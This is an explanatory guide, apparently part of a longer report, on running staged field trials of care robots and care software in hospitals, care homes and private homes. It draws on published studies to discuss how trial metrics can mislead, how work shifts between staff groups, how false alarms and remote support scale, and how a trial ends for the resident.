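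The team should also look at quiet and busy periods separately. If the new prompts helped at quiet lunchtimes but not on busy evenings, the robot could still be used in a care home at quiet times only. In the German facility, the common room was busiest after breakfast and lunch, so the trial there could start in mid-afternoon.

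## Running the institutional stage in hospitals and care homes

Care homes come before private homes in the plan because they have staff on site, but those workers' clinical duties come first. A robot that freezes in a restaurant delays a table's drinks by a few minutes. In a care home, the worker who could restart it may be helping a resident out of the bath, and at night only two or three people may be on duty in the whole building. Staff also correct many of a product's errors without telling anyone.

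Institutions also run around the clock. A home with three shifts a day has 21 shifts a week, so a trial on weekday mornings covers only five and misses everyone who works only nights or weekends. In a shared bedroom, a voice assistant that one resident has agreed to use can also wake and record the person in the next bed. A robot that moves between rooms can carry an infection, so somebody has to wipe it down. An outbreak may also close the unit and interrupt the trial.

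Boudouraki, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible and adaptive robots in care home settings*, held a workshop with four older members of the public and four professionals who had done research in care homes. The professionals worried that staff would have to oversee and clean the robots, and that training might be wasted because care workers often leave. These are opinions from eight people who had seen a demonstration, not trial results, but a team can estimate the effect of turnover. If a home has 40 care workers and a third of them leave each year, about seven of the current staff will have missed a training day held six months ago.

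### From one unit to the whole building

| Step | What happens | When to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Map the workflow | Observers follow each kind of worker through day, night and weekend shifts | The team knows who will fill, clean and rescue the product, and what that person would otherwise be doing |
| Shadow mode | The product runs on real cases while staff work as usual | The team knows which errors are dangerous and how often they occur |
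| One unit, one shift | Staff use the product with a helper nearby | Staff can stop, restart and clean it without advice |
| Other shifts | Evening, weekend and agency workers take over | Every shift has dealt with a fault |
| Other units | The product moves to a unit unlike the first | The redesign helps there too |
| Developers leave | Staff call the same helpline that customers will have | The product passes the advance rule after a month without a developer's visit |

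The workflow map should include what workers do besides the task itself. In the workshop, the professionals said that helping a resident eat is also a chance to talk and to check how the resident is. Similarly, a worker pouring tea may notice that a resident hasn't touched her last cup or seems more confused than yesterday. If a robot takes over the drinks round, the team has to decide who will check for these things and when.

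The professionals preferred robots to work "backstage", for example by carrying bedsheets. Georgadarellis (2026) similarly concludes that robots in hospital nursing currently suit auxiliary and background roles best. A team that tests a drink-serving robot in a lounge goes against this advice, so it should measure how long staff spend talking with residents before and during the trial, as well as count the drinks delivered.

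In shadow mode, a worker testing dictation software still types the official record and doesn't see the software's version until the team compares the two. The drink-serving robot can take orders at this step while care workers pour the drinks.

Some functions may never be tested on a ward during a project. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, reports that one team tested its robot's conversation skills in a hospital, except for the ability to join a conversation, which it tested only in controlled environments for ethical reasons. A hospital that bought such a robot would be the first to use that function on a ward, where the robot might interrupt a doctor who is giving bad news.

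### One robot, two kinds of ward

The last steps in the running order are necessary because a product that succeeds on one unit may fail on the next. Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008), in *Robots in organizations*, did an ethnographic study of a hospital where an autonomous robot made deliveries, watching people at work and talking to them. Staff on medical units resisted the robot, while staff on postnatal units made it part of their routine.

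The difference came from the patients. On the medical units, staff had little tolerance for interruptions and felt that the robot took more effort than it saved. Busy, cluttered corridors also made it break down. *A robot as a co-worker?*, Boinot's summary of the study, adds that critical situations were rarer on the postnatal unit and that staff there had fewer tasks to handle at once. A maintenance worker was also always there to load the linen.

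Suppose the robot needs two minutes of help ten times a shift. On the postnatal unit, this takes 20 minutes from a person whose job includes loading the robot. On a medical unit, it may interrupt a nurse ten times while she is giving out medicines, and each time she has to find her place again and may make a mistake. The robot's log would show the same ten stops on both units. The problem is worse when corridors are crowded, because the robot needs more help from staff who have little time to give it.

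Fieldwork in one hospital can't show how much each cause contributed, because the units differed in patients, corridors and loading arrangements. A team could separate the causes by giving the medical unit its own loader for a month. If the complaints stopped, that would mean the interruptions had mattered more than the corridors. For the drink-serving robot, the second unit should have busier staff or residents who need more care than those in the first, and the team should report each unit's results separately.

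### Longer runs at a care hospital in Vienna

The STRANDS project returned to the same Viennese care facility each year and planned to leave its robot there longer each time. About 350 people live there, many with dementia or several serious illnesses, and about 465 people work there. According to Quartz's *Meet Henry, he'll be taking care of you when you're old*, the results of each trial were meant to guide the next year's work.

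The first deployment, in 2014, consisted of a five-day pilot and a 15-day trial. The project kept the robot's tasks simple because nobody knew how residents would react (Hebesberger, Koertner and colleagues, 2017, *A Long-Term Autonomous Robot at a Care Hospital*). The robot patrolled the entrance area and the administration corridors, checked doors and a fire extinguisher, and greeted people in the lobby. Later trials were to last between one and four months. On CORDIS, the project promised robots that could run for at least 120 days by its end, but the description there doesn't include whether any did.

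Hawes and colleagues give the results for the first two years.

| | Care facility, 2014 | Care facility, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Project's target for one unbroken run | 15 days | 30 days |
| Longest run | 7 days 3 hours | 15 days 6 hours |
| Number of runs | 18 | 5 |
| Total running time | 20 days 19 hours | 27 days 8 hours |
| Average run | 28 hours | 5.5 days |
| Share of permitted time spent on tasks | 38.8% | 53.5% |

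In both years, the care robot managed about half of its target. The project doubled the target after 2014 although no robot had reached the first one, so the targets were research goals rather than conditions for moving to a longer trial. Extending the trial anyway was reasonable for a robot that patrolled corridors and displayed information. A company whose robot serves drinks to people with swallowing problems should not lengthen its trial without first meeting its target.

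The project measured system lifetime, which is how long the robot ran before a fatal failure or unrequested expert help. A robot could score well on this by standing in its charger for a month, so the project also measured the share of permitted time spent on tasks. In 2014, the robot was active for almost 49 hours, which was 38.8 per cent of the roughly 126 working hours in which it was allowed to operate, but less than 10 per cent of the whole period, including nights and weekends. A buyer who wants to use a robot in the evening needs to know which percentage a company is quoting.

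It also matters whether the robot requested the help. *Sobi* used a similar measure for its patrol robot and recorded four interventions that the robot had not requested. It also recorded nine remote connections made at the robot's request. Only the four unrequested interventions ended a run, but a care home without an engineer on call would have had to deal with all 13 events.

Crashes and deadlocks in the project's early software caused most of the failures in 2014. The developers then made the software more robust. Of the seven runs in the care facility and the office in 2015, only two ended because of bugs in the project's software. Four ended because of other software or hardware faults, and one ended because a decorator switched the robot off. Laboratory tests would not have included this kind of interruption, and a label on the switch might have prevented it.

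Many smaller failures never ended a run. Hawes and colleagues counted how often the two robots tried to recover from navigation problems in 2015.

| Problem | Recovery attempts | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Something pressed the bumper | 325 | 177 (54%) |
| The robot could not find a way through | 1,700 | 707 (42%) |
| Stuck on carpet | 263 | 16 (6%) |

That averages about 37 attempts a day from the first day of the runs to the last. An attempt counted as successful if no other failure followed within a minute or a metre, so a robot that freed itself and got stuck again two metres further on still counted as recovered. Most of these attempts needed no human help, but people nearby still had to wait or walk around the robot.

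In *Robot deployment in long-term care* (Gerling, Hebesberger and colleagues, 2016), a robot led walking groups for residents with severe dementia twice a week for a month. The therapists thought it improved the mood and held the group together. One restless woman used it as a landmark and stayed closer to the others. But when the robot got stuck, the therapists found it more of a burden than a help. At these times the software was often working correctly, and the robot was waiting for people to leave it enough room to move safely. This can take a long time in a busy corridor, and the log still recorded the robot as running while the residents stood waiting.

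Staff surveys can also miss residents' problems. In 2014, 87 per cent of the staff who answered a question about the robot's volume were satisfied with it, but observers in the lobby saw older people holding their heads close to the robot to hear it and squinting at its small text. Many residents could not have answered a questionnaire, so without the observers the team would have concluded that the voice was loud enough. Even the observations make the robot look better than it was, because they leave out six sessions that did not take place because of technical problems with the robot.

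Results are also harder to interpret when the robot learns during the trial. *The When, Where, and How*, by Hanheide, Hebesberger and Krajník, studied the robot as an information terminal that adapted when and where it offered its services. Successful interactions per day rose during the 2015 deployment, but Hawes and colleagues note that they had no control group. Residents might have got used to the robot. The team could have checked by having the robot use its learned timetable on half the days, chosen at random, and a fixed timetable on the others.

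### A voice system from speech to reminder

Record-keeping software can't collide with anyone, but an error in it can spread far before someone notices. *Evaluating a Multi-Agent Voice-Enabled Smart Speaker for Care Homes* (Dehghani, Kureshi and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that lets care workers dictate notes, ask about residents and set reminders.

Suppose a worker says, "Margaret walked to lunch today, remind me to check her blood pressure at two." A speech recogniser turns the sound into text. A language model then picks out the resident, the category of care and the reminder, and the system stores the note in a database. When another worker asks about Margaret, the system searches the database and a language model composes the answer. A separate part of the system puts the reminder in a calendar and announces it at two o'clock. If the recogniser transcribes "Margaret" as "Margot",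 the worker will check the wrong resident's blood pressure even if every later step works perfectly.

The researchers combined supervised trials in two care homes in Hull with controlled tests. They analysed 330 spoken transcripts, 184 of which contained reminders, in 11 categories of care, and compared three language models.

| | GPT-5.2 | LLaMA-3 | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the right resident | 100% | 97.9% | 66.4% |
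| Found reminders, out of 184 | 184 | 131 | 107 |
| Invented reminders, out of 146 transcripts without one | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Created the right number of calendar entries | 84.7% | 55.7% | 55.7% |

GPT-5.2 missed no reminders but falsely detected one in a quarter of the transcripts that had none. For a resident who needs medicine, an unnecessary reminder is usually safer than a missing one. But a home that records 100 notes without reminders a day would have about 25 false ones to dismiss, and workers may start to dismiss real ones too. Some of the transcripts were deliberately misleading, so the rate in ordinary use could be lower.

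The paper reports reminder recognition rates of 89 per cent for GPT-5.2, 71 per cent for LLaMA-3 and 58 per cent for Qwen, but these percentages are not comparable. The GPT-5.2 figure is the share of all 330 transcripts that the model classified correctly, while the LLaMA-3 and Qwen figures are based on how many of the 184 reminders each model found. Measured the same way as GPT-5.2, LLaMA-3 would score 84 per cent and Qwen 77 per cent.

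The calendar result also shows less than it seems to, because the test checks only whether the number of entries is right. A reminder set for two in the morning instead of two in the afternoon would pass. Dehghani and colleagues say future tests should check what each entry is for, when it is due and whom it concerns.

### How errors add up along the chain

Each link in such a chain can look reliable while the whole chain is not. The figures in this example are invented.

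| Step | Correct when the earlier steps were correct | Still correct after this step |
|---|---|---|
| Turn speech into text | 97% | 97% |
| Identify the resident | 99% | 96% |
| Find the reminder | 95% | 91% |
| Set the right time | 95% | 87% |
| Reach a worker who can act | 98% | 85% |

The last column is the product of the percentages: 0.97 × 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 0.85. If workers dictate 40 reminders a day, about six will go wrong, even though no step fails more than one time in 20.

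A team that tests each step separately, on clean input, can't multiply the results to get the accuracy of the whole chain, because a mumbled sentence in a noisy lounge may defeat several steps at once. The chain would be right 95 per cent of the time, the same as its weakest step, if the failures always coincided, and 84 per cent of the time if they never did, because the error rates would then add up to 16 per cent. The team can find the true figure only by following whole requests from the worker's words to the worker who acts on them. Dehghani and colleagues make the same case for end-to-end testing. Their model adds up the expected errors of all the steps and requires the total to stay below a limit, but they do not set the limit.

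Their results do not cover the whole system either. They give no error rate for the speech recogniser, and they tested retrieval with only five questions, which they call indicative. They did not measure the system's response time or compare its performance across accents, noise levels or speech impairments. Each category of care involved only three residents, so the perfect score for identifying residents may not hold in a home where several share a first name.

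The test also differed from live care. Care workers spoke to the system in the two homes, but researchers supervised them, the stored records were synthetic or anonymised, and nobody used the output to care for a resident. The natural next step would be shadow mode, with workers' notes about real residents. After that, the system could read each reminder back and wait for the worker to confirm it, as Dehghani and colleagues recommend when the system is unsure. If workers caught nine in ten mistakes, the six bad reminders a day in the example would fall to fewer than one. Workers would have to make 40 confirmations a day, so the team should measure how long these take.

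### When the clinic cannot supply what the software needs

Google's software for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes, analyzes photographs of the retina. In tests on stored images, it had performed about as well as specialists. A 2020 study by Beede, Baylor and colleagues followed its use at 11 clinics in Thailand, where nurses took the photographs between their other duties.

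In the first six months, the software rejected 21 per cent of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Many screening rooms were not dark enough for patients' pupils to open fully. Slow internet connections also delayed the results. Rejecting a blurred image was correct, but the clinic then had to send the patient to a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a day off work.

An accuracy figure for graded images leaves out patients whose photographs the software can't grade. Suppose 100 people have the disease, the software can't grade photographs of 21 of them, and it detects the disease in 90 per cent of the rest, or about 71 people. If half of the other 21 travel to a specialist, the programme finds about 82 in total. Better software would not help those who stayed at home, but taking the photographs in a darker room might, by making them clear enough to grade.

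The project continued after the clinic study exposed problems with rooms, connections and referrals. These problems did not show that the software read good photographs badly. In a later study at nine primary care sites in Thailand, published in 2022, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues analysed results from 7,651 patients. The software detected 91 per cent of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85 per cent for specialists who read the images. In 2024 Google announced that it would license the system to partners in Thailand and India.

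### Withdrawing the developers, and counting the work they leave

Developers who stay nearby can keep a weak product running for months. In *Adapting a General Purpose Social Robot for Paediatric Rehabilitation through In-situ Design*, Martí Carrillo, Butchart and colleagues (2017) planned from the start to leave. They programmed NAO, a small humanoid robot, to lead exercises for children, most of whom had cerebral palsy, at a hospital in Melbourne. For the first ten months, they visited every week and often controlled the robot from a laptop while therapists helped design its exercises.

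In the second phase, the researchers removed the remote control and the engineering support. They watched from behind a one-way mirror while the robot led sessions of up to 30 minutes. The early results cover 14 sessions with nine patients and five therapists. Next, the researchers want the robot to work on the ward without a therapist, and only then in patients' homes. This order removes one kind of helper at a time. But the sessions took place at an arranged time with the developers in the next room, so they do not show what a therapist would do with a faulty robot on an ordinary evening.

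Once the developers leave, their work passes to staff, and often to different staff from the ones the product is supposed to help. The following figures for the drink-serving robot, in minutes per day, are invented.

| Work | Before the robot | With the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Care workers serve drinks | 150 | 70 |
| Care workers check drinks and free the robot | 0 | 35 |
| Kitchen staff prepare and load drinks | 20 | 40 |
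| Cleaners disinfect the robot | 0 | 15 |
| Night staff charge it and report faults | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 170 | 170 |

A survey of care workers would show that the robot saves them 45 minutes a day. The home saves nothing, because the kitchen, the cleaners and the night shift together now do 45 more minutes of work. The manager may still think the exchange worthwhile if care workers are the hardest staff to recruit. But she has to give the other workers time for the extra work, or they will load the robot late and skip the cleaning.

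Measurements of this kind are scarce. IFR's *Social Robotics in Long-Term Care*, which describes a pilot of the social robot Navel that began in two German care homes in late 2023, says the evidence on staff workload is limited and mixed. A team that timed the work of every staff group for two weeks before its trial and for two weeks after the developers left would add useful evidence whatever the result.

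### What staff presence hides about use at home

The walking groups in Vienna show how much help can go unnoticed in a trial that appears to involve only a resident and a robot. About six of the ten participants tried to use the touchscreen, but they needed a therapist's guidance. Even a screen with a single button for making the robot continue confused people who had forgotten what the button was for. A log of button presses would record that residents had used the robot, but not that a therapist had pointed to the button.

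Staff who can't help a robot themselves can also fetch somebody else, which a person living alone can't do. In interviews after the first Vienna trial, six of ten employees said they had come across the robot calling for help. Two of them helped it and four fetched somebody else, in some cases because they didn't know what to do or feared breaking it.

In the 2015 deployments, people pushed the robots clear about three times a day. Suppose a robot in a private home gets stuck at the same rate, at random, so it runs for eight hours on average before each stop. If only a carer who visits at nine in the morning and six in the evening could free it, the robot would stand still for about half of every day. A flat has less traffic than a care-home entrance, so the robot might get stuck less often, but each wait would be just as long.

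The team can measure some of this dependence before it leaves the care home. If a resident agrees, the team can run the product in her room for an hour while a care worker watches from the doorway and steps in only to prevent harm. The worker notes each time she would normally have helped, and what happened when she didn't. If the resident gives up on getting a drink after the second misunderstanding, the team learns that a success in the lounge depended on somebody repeating the question. The test can't reproduce a night alone, because the resident knows someone is at the door.

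## Running the home stage

In a private home, the resident has to deal with whatever the robot does until the next visitor arrives. The team therefore has to withdraw its staff gradually, decide beforehand what should happen when something breaks, and plan for eventually removing the robot.

### From the first visit to the follow-up

This is a possible timetable for one home. The lengths are examples, and a product with more dangerous errors needs longer ones.

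| Step | Length | Who is in the home | When to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home survey | One visit | Resident and a team member | The resident accepts every change the home would need |
| Installation | One or two days | Resident and an engineer | The robot finds its way and every stop control works |
| Accompanied use | Three days | Resident and a carer or team member | The resident can start, stop and refuse the robot without prompting |
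| Short unsupervised periods | A week, from one hour up to a whole night | Resident alone, with somebody a few minutes away | The resident or remote support has solved every fault |
| Ordinary use | At least four weeks | Resident and the usual visitors | The agreed end date arrives, or a stopping rule applies |
| Removal | One day | Resident, an engineer and a carer | The home is as it was, and the resident has another way to get drinks |
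| Follow-up | A week and three months later | Resident and a team member | Nothing the trial caused still needs attention |

The rules on consent and assent apply at every step, including for a resident whose capacity changes during the trial.

The home survey determines who can take part, and so what the results will mean. In 2015, for example, researchers placed Hobbit, a one-armed robot 125 centimetres tall, with older people in Austria, Greece and Sweden for about three weeks each. *Enabling Long-term Human-Robot Interaction* (Bajones, 2023) describes how the researchers checked each home first. They removed some carpets and mirrors, cleared cables and furniture from narrow spaces, and put ramps over some thresholds. They turned down homes with stairs, fixed carpets or free-roaming pets, and people with advanced dementia, a pacemaker or round-the-clock care.

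Each exclusion made sense for a prototype, but together they mean that the researchers tested Hobbit in tidied, single-floor homes with people who lived alone and could learn to use it. A team should publish the number of homes it turned down as well as the number it used. If it surveys 50 homes and can use 20, its results apply to at most two in five of those homes. It should also list every change it made to the homes, because residents will reverse them. Hobbit's users were glad to put their carpets and furniture back after the trial.

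The survey should also test the product's screens and speech with the person who will use it. Hobbit's researchers showed people its screens on a tablet, at the distance they would have to read them from, and simulated a spoken exchange. For the drink-serving robot, a team member could play the new prompts from the kitchen doorway while the television is on.

Before involving residents, team members can try the product in their own homes. *Living with a Mobile Companion Robot in your Own Apartment* (Gross, Scheidig and colleagues, 2019) describes this step for a robot that greets people, reminds them of appointments and suggests activities. The researchers tested it in a furnished laboratory flat, then for several days in staff members' homes, then for two days in one older volunteer's flat, before placing it in 20 homes for a week each. Staff members' homes have real clutter, and the staff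 can repair the robot. But they also know what not to do with it, so a trouble-free trial there is weak evidence that a resident's first week will go well.

During the short unsupervised periods, the team should deliberately cause at least one harmless fault, such as disconnecting the internet, to see how the resident copes. The team can't learn this from a week without faults.

### Measuring how difficult a home is

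Researchers often call a test flat "cramped" or "cluttered", but these words are too vague for comparing flats. SERROGA, an earlier Ilmenau project, used numbers instead. In *Robot Companion for Domestic Health Assistance*, Gross, Mueller and colleagues start with the floor map that the robot builds to navigate. They subtract the area covered by furniture from the total floor area to get the free space. They then subtract a margin as wide as the robot's radius around every obstacle, which leaves the area where the robot's centre can go. The clearance is this navigable area divided by the total floor area.

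The smallest flat had a total area of 21.6 square metres, of which 11.4 were free and 4.7 were navigable. Its clearance, the navigable area divided by the total area, was 0.22.

Three more measures describe the routes. The shape factor is the length of the navigable area's outline divided by the square root of that area. It is 4 for a square and rises as the outline becomes more jagged. Path length is the total length of the lines down the middle of all possible routes, and it affects how long the robot needs to search for somebody. Passage width is the average distance from those lines to the nearest obstacle.

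| Measure | Laboratory flat | Three staff homes | Nine older people's homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total area | 50.3 m² | 47.3–73.8 m² | 21.6–46.2 m² |
| Clearance | 0.35 | 0.24–0.31 | 0.21–0.27 |
| Shape factor | 14.4 | 16.3–17.2 | 9.1–13.6 |
| Path length | 44.3 m | 46.3–58.3 m | 14.1–27.1 m |
| Passage width | 0.98 m | 0.80–0.97 m | 0.75–0.95 m |

Gross and colleagues conclude that the differences are small enough for results from the laboratory and staff homes to carry over to the older people's homes. That seems optimistic for the laboratory results, because the laboratory flat had wider passages than all nine homes and 30 to 67 per cent more clearance. The staff homes are a closer match on both measures, though the robot had much further to search in them. Space was tightest in the older people's homes, yet the preliminary tests there lasted only two or three hours each because of the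 residents' physical condition, compared with eight hours in each staff home.

Clearance depends on the robot as well as the flat, since a wider robot needs a wider margin. A team that changes the robot's base has to recalculate the clearance. The measures also leave out anything missing from a two-dimensional map, such as a loose rug, a sloping threshold or a cat. The researchers mapped lighting separately because a camera can fail in a dark room even if the passages are wide.

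The drink-serving team could use clearance to choose its homes. If it picks only roomy flats for the first trial, it should say so, and it should also test the robot in homes with a clearance near 0.2 before claiming that it works in homes generally. The team should still count homes rather than orders when judging how much evidence it has.

### A feeding robot on campus and at home

One product has gone from public rooms to a private home with the same user in both. In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues tested a feeding arm that picks up food with a fork and lets the user choose each bite on a phone or tablet. Six people with motor impairments each ate one meal with it on the University of Washington's campus. One of them, Jonathan Ko, who is paralysed after a spinal cord injury, then used it at home.

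| | Campus | Home |
|---|---|---|
| People | Ko and five others | Ko |
| Meals | One each | Ten in five days |
| Place | Cafeteria, office or conference room | Ko's wheelchair or bed |
| Picking up food | 137 of 182 attempts succeeded (75%) | At least 80% succeeded in five of the ten meals |
| Steering the arm directly | Not available | Available |
| Researchers present | Three | Two or three |

The campus study was already more demanding than a laboratory test, because people brought their own devices and ate real meals. One man, who controlled his phone by voice, couldn't send the arm away until he had finished chewing and the conversation had paused, so his bites took a median of almost two and a half minutes.

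Every campus meal needed at least one intervention. Users solved 47 problems themselves through the app, and researchers stepped in 24 times, for example to move a plate, realign the fork or restart software. The researchers repaired the software twice during the study, so the six users used three versions of the robot.

At home, the difficulties came mostly from the surroundings. Ko alternated between days in bed and days in his wheelchair, which changed the angles between his face, the plate and the arm. His laptop and the joystick he operates with his mouth left the arm so little room that he compared it to "threading a needle". Light reflecting from his forehead disrupted the face detection until a caregiver put a cap on him. Transport had also damaged a screw hole in the camera's case, which threw off the camera's angle. This could move the fork about five millimetres off centre, enough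 to make food roll away. Ko adds in the University of Washington's account of the trial that too heavy a robot might tilt a table.

Ko ate all ten meals because he could adjust the robot and take over from it. When face detection failed, he steered the arm to his mouth himself, which at first took many movements. He then changed the arm's resting position so that a single button press would bring the fork to his mouth. The researchers had not foreseen this solution, and they write that they had underestimated how often users would need such controls.

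The home trial also showed when the robot was worth using. Ko set himself five goals. He ate while watching television, had dinner alongside a caregiver, and fed himself while a caregiver did the laundry. He could not eat while working, because he writes by dictation and can't dictate while chewing. His caregivers said that on busy mornings it was quicker to feed him themselves. Measuring only successful bites would have missed the time they needed to set up the robot.

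It is unclear how far these results apply to other users, because Ko helped design the robot and co-wrote the paper, so he knew it far better than a customer would. His five days count as accompanied use in the running order above. The researchers' presence changed how he ate. He said that without them he would have taken a bite, worked for half an hour and then taken another. Nanavati and colleagues say that researchers should not be present during longer trials.

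### One robot, three settings and a hidden operator

In *Exploiting Ability for Human Adaptation to Facilitate Improved Human-Robot Interaction and Acceptance*, Caleb-Solly, Dogramadzi and colleagues tested Kompaï, a wheeled robot with a touchscreen, in all three kinds of setting, with different people in each. They tested it with eight people aged 64 to 78 in a British studio flat set up for research, with one man with early dementia in his room in a British care home, and with a Dutch couple aged 84 and 90 in their own apartment for two days. An operator controlled the robot in every setting.

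In the studio flat, people spoke before the robot was listening. It displayed a red sign when it was not listening and a green one when it was, but users who weren't facing the screen couldn't see either. When the robot failed to understand, it asked them to repeat themselves. They did so at once, before it had started listening again, which caused more errors. Most gave up on speech after four or five failed attempts and used the touchscreen.

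The man in the care home tried to operate the robot with his television remote control. He also told it to "come here", a command it did not have. Most of the other participants soon learned the right commands, but he and two others did not. He also had trouble remembering the names of places the robot could go. When he kept speaking too early, the operator made the robot tell him to wait. This helped, but a product without an operator would have to detect the problem on its own.

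The couple's visit produced mostly opinions. The wife said she would never do the exercises the robot suggested, and the husband thought the robot was incomplete without arms. When it kept apologising for not understanding, she joked that it needed a doctor. Because the visit lasted only two days and involved an operator, it could not show whether she would still find the repeated apologies funny after two weeks.

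Caleb-Solly and colleagues had hoped to run long trials, but the robot lacked autonomy and they doubted that it would stay stable in continuous use, so only two younger adults had it overnight. Stopping there was sensible, though it meant that the home visit tested the idea of such a robot rather than a product that could stay in the home. Participants' ratings would have been a poor guide to whether the robot was ready. One woman, for example, made many errors and still gave it top marks for ease of use.

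### Three weeks with Hobbit

The Hobbit trials went further, because users could do what they liked with the robot, day and night, without researchers in the room. Published accounts differ on the number of homes. *Results of Field Trials with a Mobile Service Robot for Older Adults* (Bajones, Fischinger and colleagues) gives 16, while *User Experience Results of Setting Free a Service Robot for Older Adults* (Vincze, Bajones and colleagues, 2017) gives 18. The thesis contains both numbers. Researchers placed robots with 18 people, and the main results cover 16 of them.

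The difference matters because the homes missing from an analysis may be the ones where things went worst. The article says all its users interacted with Hobbit every day. But one Swedish home's log contains only 15 inputs of any kind in about three weeks, so either that home is one of the two left out or its log is incomplete.

The thesis records how well each function worked on the 268 days the robots were in use. Its figures add up to these totals.

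| Function | Days it worked fully | Days it worked partly | Days it did not work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing music and other audio | 235 | 15 | 18 |
| Coming when called | 192 | 48 | 28 |
| Going to a chosen place | 183 | 61 | 24 |
| Emergency function | 155 | 82 | 31 |
| Following the user | 40 | 31 | 197 |
| Calendar reminders | 18 | 147 | 103 |
| Picking up objects | 14 | 87 | 167 |

Bajones reports higher percentages because he counts a partly working day as half a working day. He gives 71 and 76 per cent for the emergency function in the two halves of the trial, but it worked fully on only 58 per cent of days. His method may be fair for a music player, but an emergency function that partly works can fail when somebody falls.

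The table leaves out another 75 days, when the robots were switched off. With those days included, the emergency function was fully available on 45 per cent of the days after the introduction.

Hobbit's function for picking things up from the floor was among those that failed most in the home trials, working fully on about one day in 20. In an earlier survey of 113 older people, described by Vincze and colleagues, 86 per cent of those who answered wanted a robot to do this, since bending down can lead to a fall.

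The software often mistook a hand reaching for the touchscreen for the "come closer" gesture, which made it look in the logs as if many people preferred gestures to the touchscreen. Nobody was there to see this happen, and the researchers worked it out later by reproducing the error in the laboratory. A home team should compare the log with what a resident does during accompanied use.

The trial also compared two versions of Hobbit. For the first 11 days, the robot behaved like a device. For the rest, it started conversations, used the person's name and offered to return favours. Bajones attributes changes between the two halves mainly to the new behaviour, but everyone had the versions in the same order, so fading novelty or accumulated annoyance could have caused the same changes. A crossover trial would have separated the effect of the behaviour from the effect of time. The researchers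 also made the robot offer favours less often during the trial, because people found the offers irritating.

Most users found Hobbit easy to use, and all but one thought it safe to have at home, but none said that it made them feel safer. Ten of the 16 felt more negative about emotional interaction with robots after the trial than before, and two felt more positive. Nine had less confidence in their ability to cope by the last day, although that change could be due to chance. The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show that the robot caused any of these changes, but the researchers took the more negative attitudes as a sign that the robot had made some people insecure and anxious.

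### When something fails and nobody is near

Whether a robot can safely stop after a fault depends on where in the home it stops, though engineers often treat stopping as the safe response. If the drink-serving robot freezes in the bedroom doorway at night, the resident may be unable to reach the toilet. The team could keep the robot in the living room after bedtime and make sure that the resident can push it aside when its power is off. They could also leave a jug of water within her reach so that she can still drink if the robot breaks down.

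The feeding arm has a harder version of the same problem, since it may stop with a fork near the face of somebody who can't push it away. It moves only while a monitoring program keeps confirming that all is well, and it stops if half a second passes without a confirmation or if the fork meets more than a small force. The user can then restart the arm or steer it away through the app. With only an emergency button, Ko would have had to wait for somebody to free him.

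Remote support can fix faults that the resident can't. Hobbit's users could telephone one named person at any hour, and that person passed technical problems to the right engineer. In the 20-home Ilmenau trial, engineers could connect to the robot remotely and restart a crashed program. Users also learned to push the robot if it got stuck. No technician visited during the five full days of use, but a buyer would still need to know how often somebody restarted the software or pushed the robot.

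The robot's uptime varied widely between homes. It ran for more than 98 per cent of the time in four of the first seven homes that Gross and colleagues list, but for only 59 of 151 hours (39 per cent) in another. A resident of that home who depended on the robot for reminders would have missed most of them.

The product also has to report its own failures, because a resident with dementia may not notice them. It could send a signal every few minutes, so that support staff telephone when the signals stop. It should send each signal only after completing a small task, such as checking that its screen responds to a command. Otherwise, a program stuck in a loop, as the Hobbit robot's control software sometimes was, can keep sending signals while doing nothing useful.

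Too many alerts are as much of a problem as too few. During the trials, Hobbit raised 555 emergency calls by itself and users triggered another 94, none of them for a real emergency. The robot's own false alarms averaged about two per day of use. If that rate continued and a person had one serious fall a year, a daughter who received the calls would get about 750 false alarms for each real one, and she would probably stop answering. Because nobody had an emergency, the trials also could not show whether Hobbit would have detected one. One participant doubted that the button on the robot would help, because a person lying on the floor could not reach it.

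A home sensor also depends on someone responding to its alerts. Before a sensor trial, the team should write down who receives an alert at each hour, how long that person has to respond, and who is contacted next if they don't. The team should then record what happened after each alert as well as whether it was correct, because even an accurate alert doesn't help if it goes to a phone that is switched off.

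Support work grows with the number of homes. The Hobbit project had five robots, so one contact person could know every user. A company serving 100 homes, each with two false alarms a day, would receive 200 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, handling them would take nearly 17 hours. A small trial with excellent support can therefore make a product look safer than it will be once the company sells it widely.

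### Household robots in 2026

Hobbit and the Ilmenau robots needed a map of each home and relied on fixed routines. Newer robots use general AI models, which companies hope will work in unfamiliar rooms. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, reports that in its own test in 30 unfamiliar homes, its robot completed 56 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for another model. GigaAI, a Chinese company, has a household trial involving 100 robots.

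Figure's test addresses a gap in the older work, in which researchers spent a day or more preparing each home. Its comparison with another model is also more informative than a success rate alone. But a robot that completes 56 per cent of its tasks leaves the rest unfinished, and somebody has to deal with the result. A person who uses a walker may trip over a dropped shirt that a healthy owner could simply pick up.

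A care provider can't tell from the number of homes or the completion rate whether the occupants needed care. The provider should ask who lived in the homes, whether they were present, who reset the robot after a failure, and whether it ever worked with nobody from the company watching or connected. The same questions apply to robots that clean homes on paid visits, since a customer's payment is evidence of demand for cleaning but not that the robot could safely stay overnight with somebody who can't get out of its way.

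### Taking the robot away

When a home trial goes well, ending it takes something useful away from the user. Most of Hobbit's users missed the robot for about a day and were then glad to have their homes back. But one person who lived alone had called it "like a treasure", because it gave them something new to explore. We can't assume that person felt the same way as the others when the robot was removed.

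Losing a product matters more when it does something the person can't do alone. An occupational therapist judged that the feeding robot moved Ko from being dependent at meals to needing only supervision. When such a trial ends, the user goes back to being fed by someone else. Few users could afford to buy the same robot, since its parts cost about 50,000 dollars. Nanavati and colleagues list two commercial feeding robots for less than 9,000 dollars, and a team could arrange for a participant to try one before removing the research robot.

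Before the trial begins, the team should decide how it will end and tell the resident when the product will be removed, whether she can keep it, and who would repair it if she did. The care provider should continue her usual visits throughout the trial. If it cancels her afternoon visit because a robot now brings the tea, she may lose the robot in week six and wait another month for the visit to resume.

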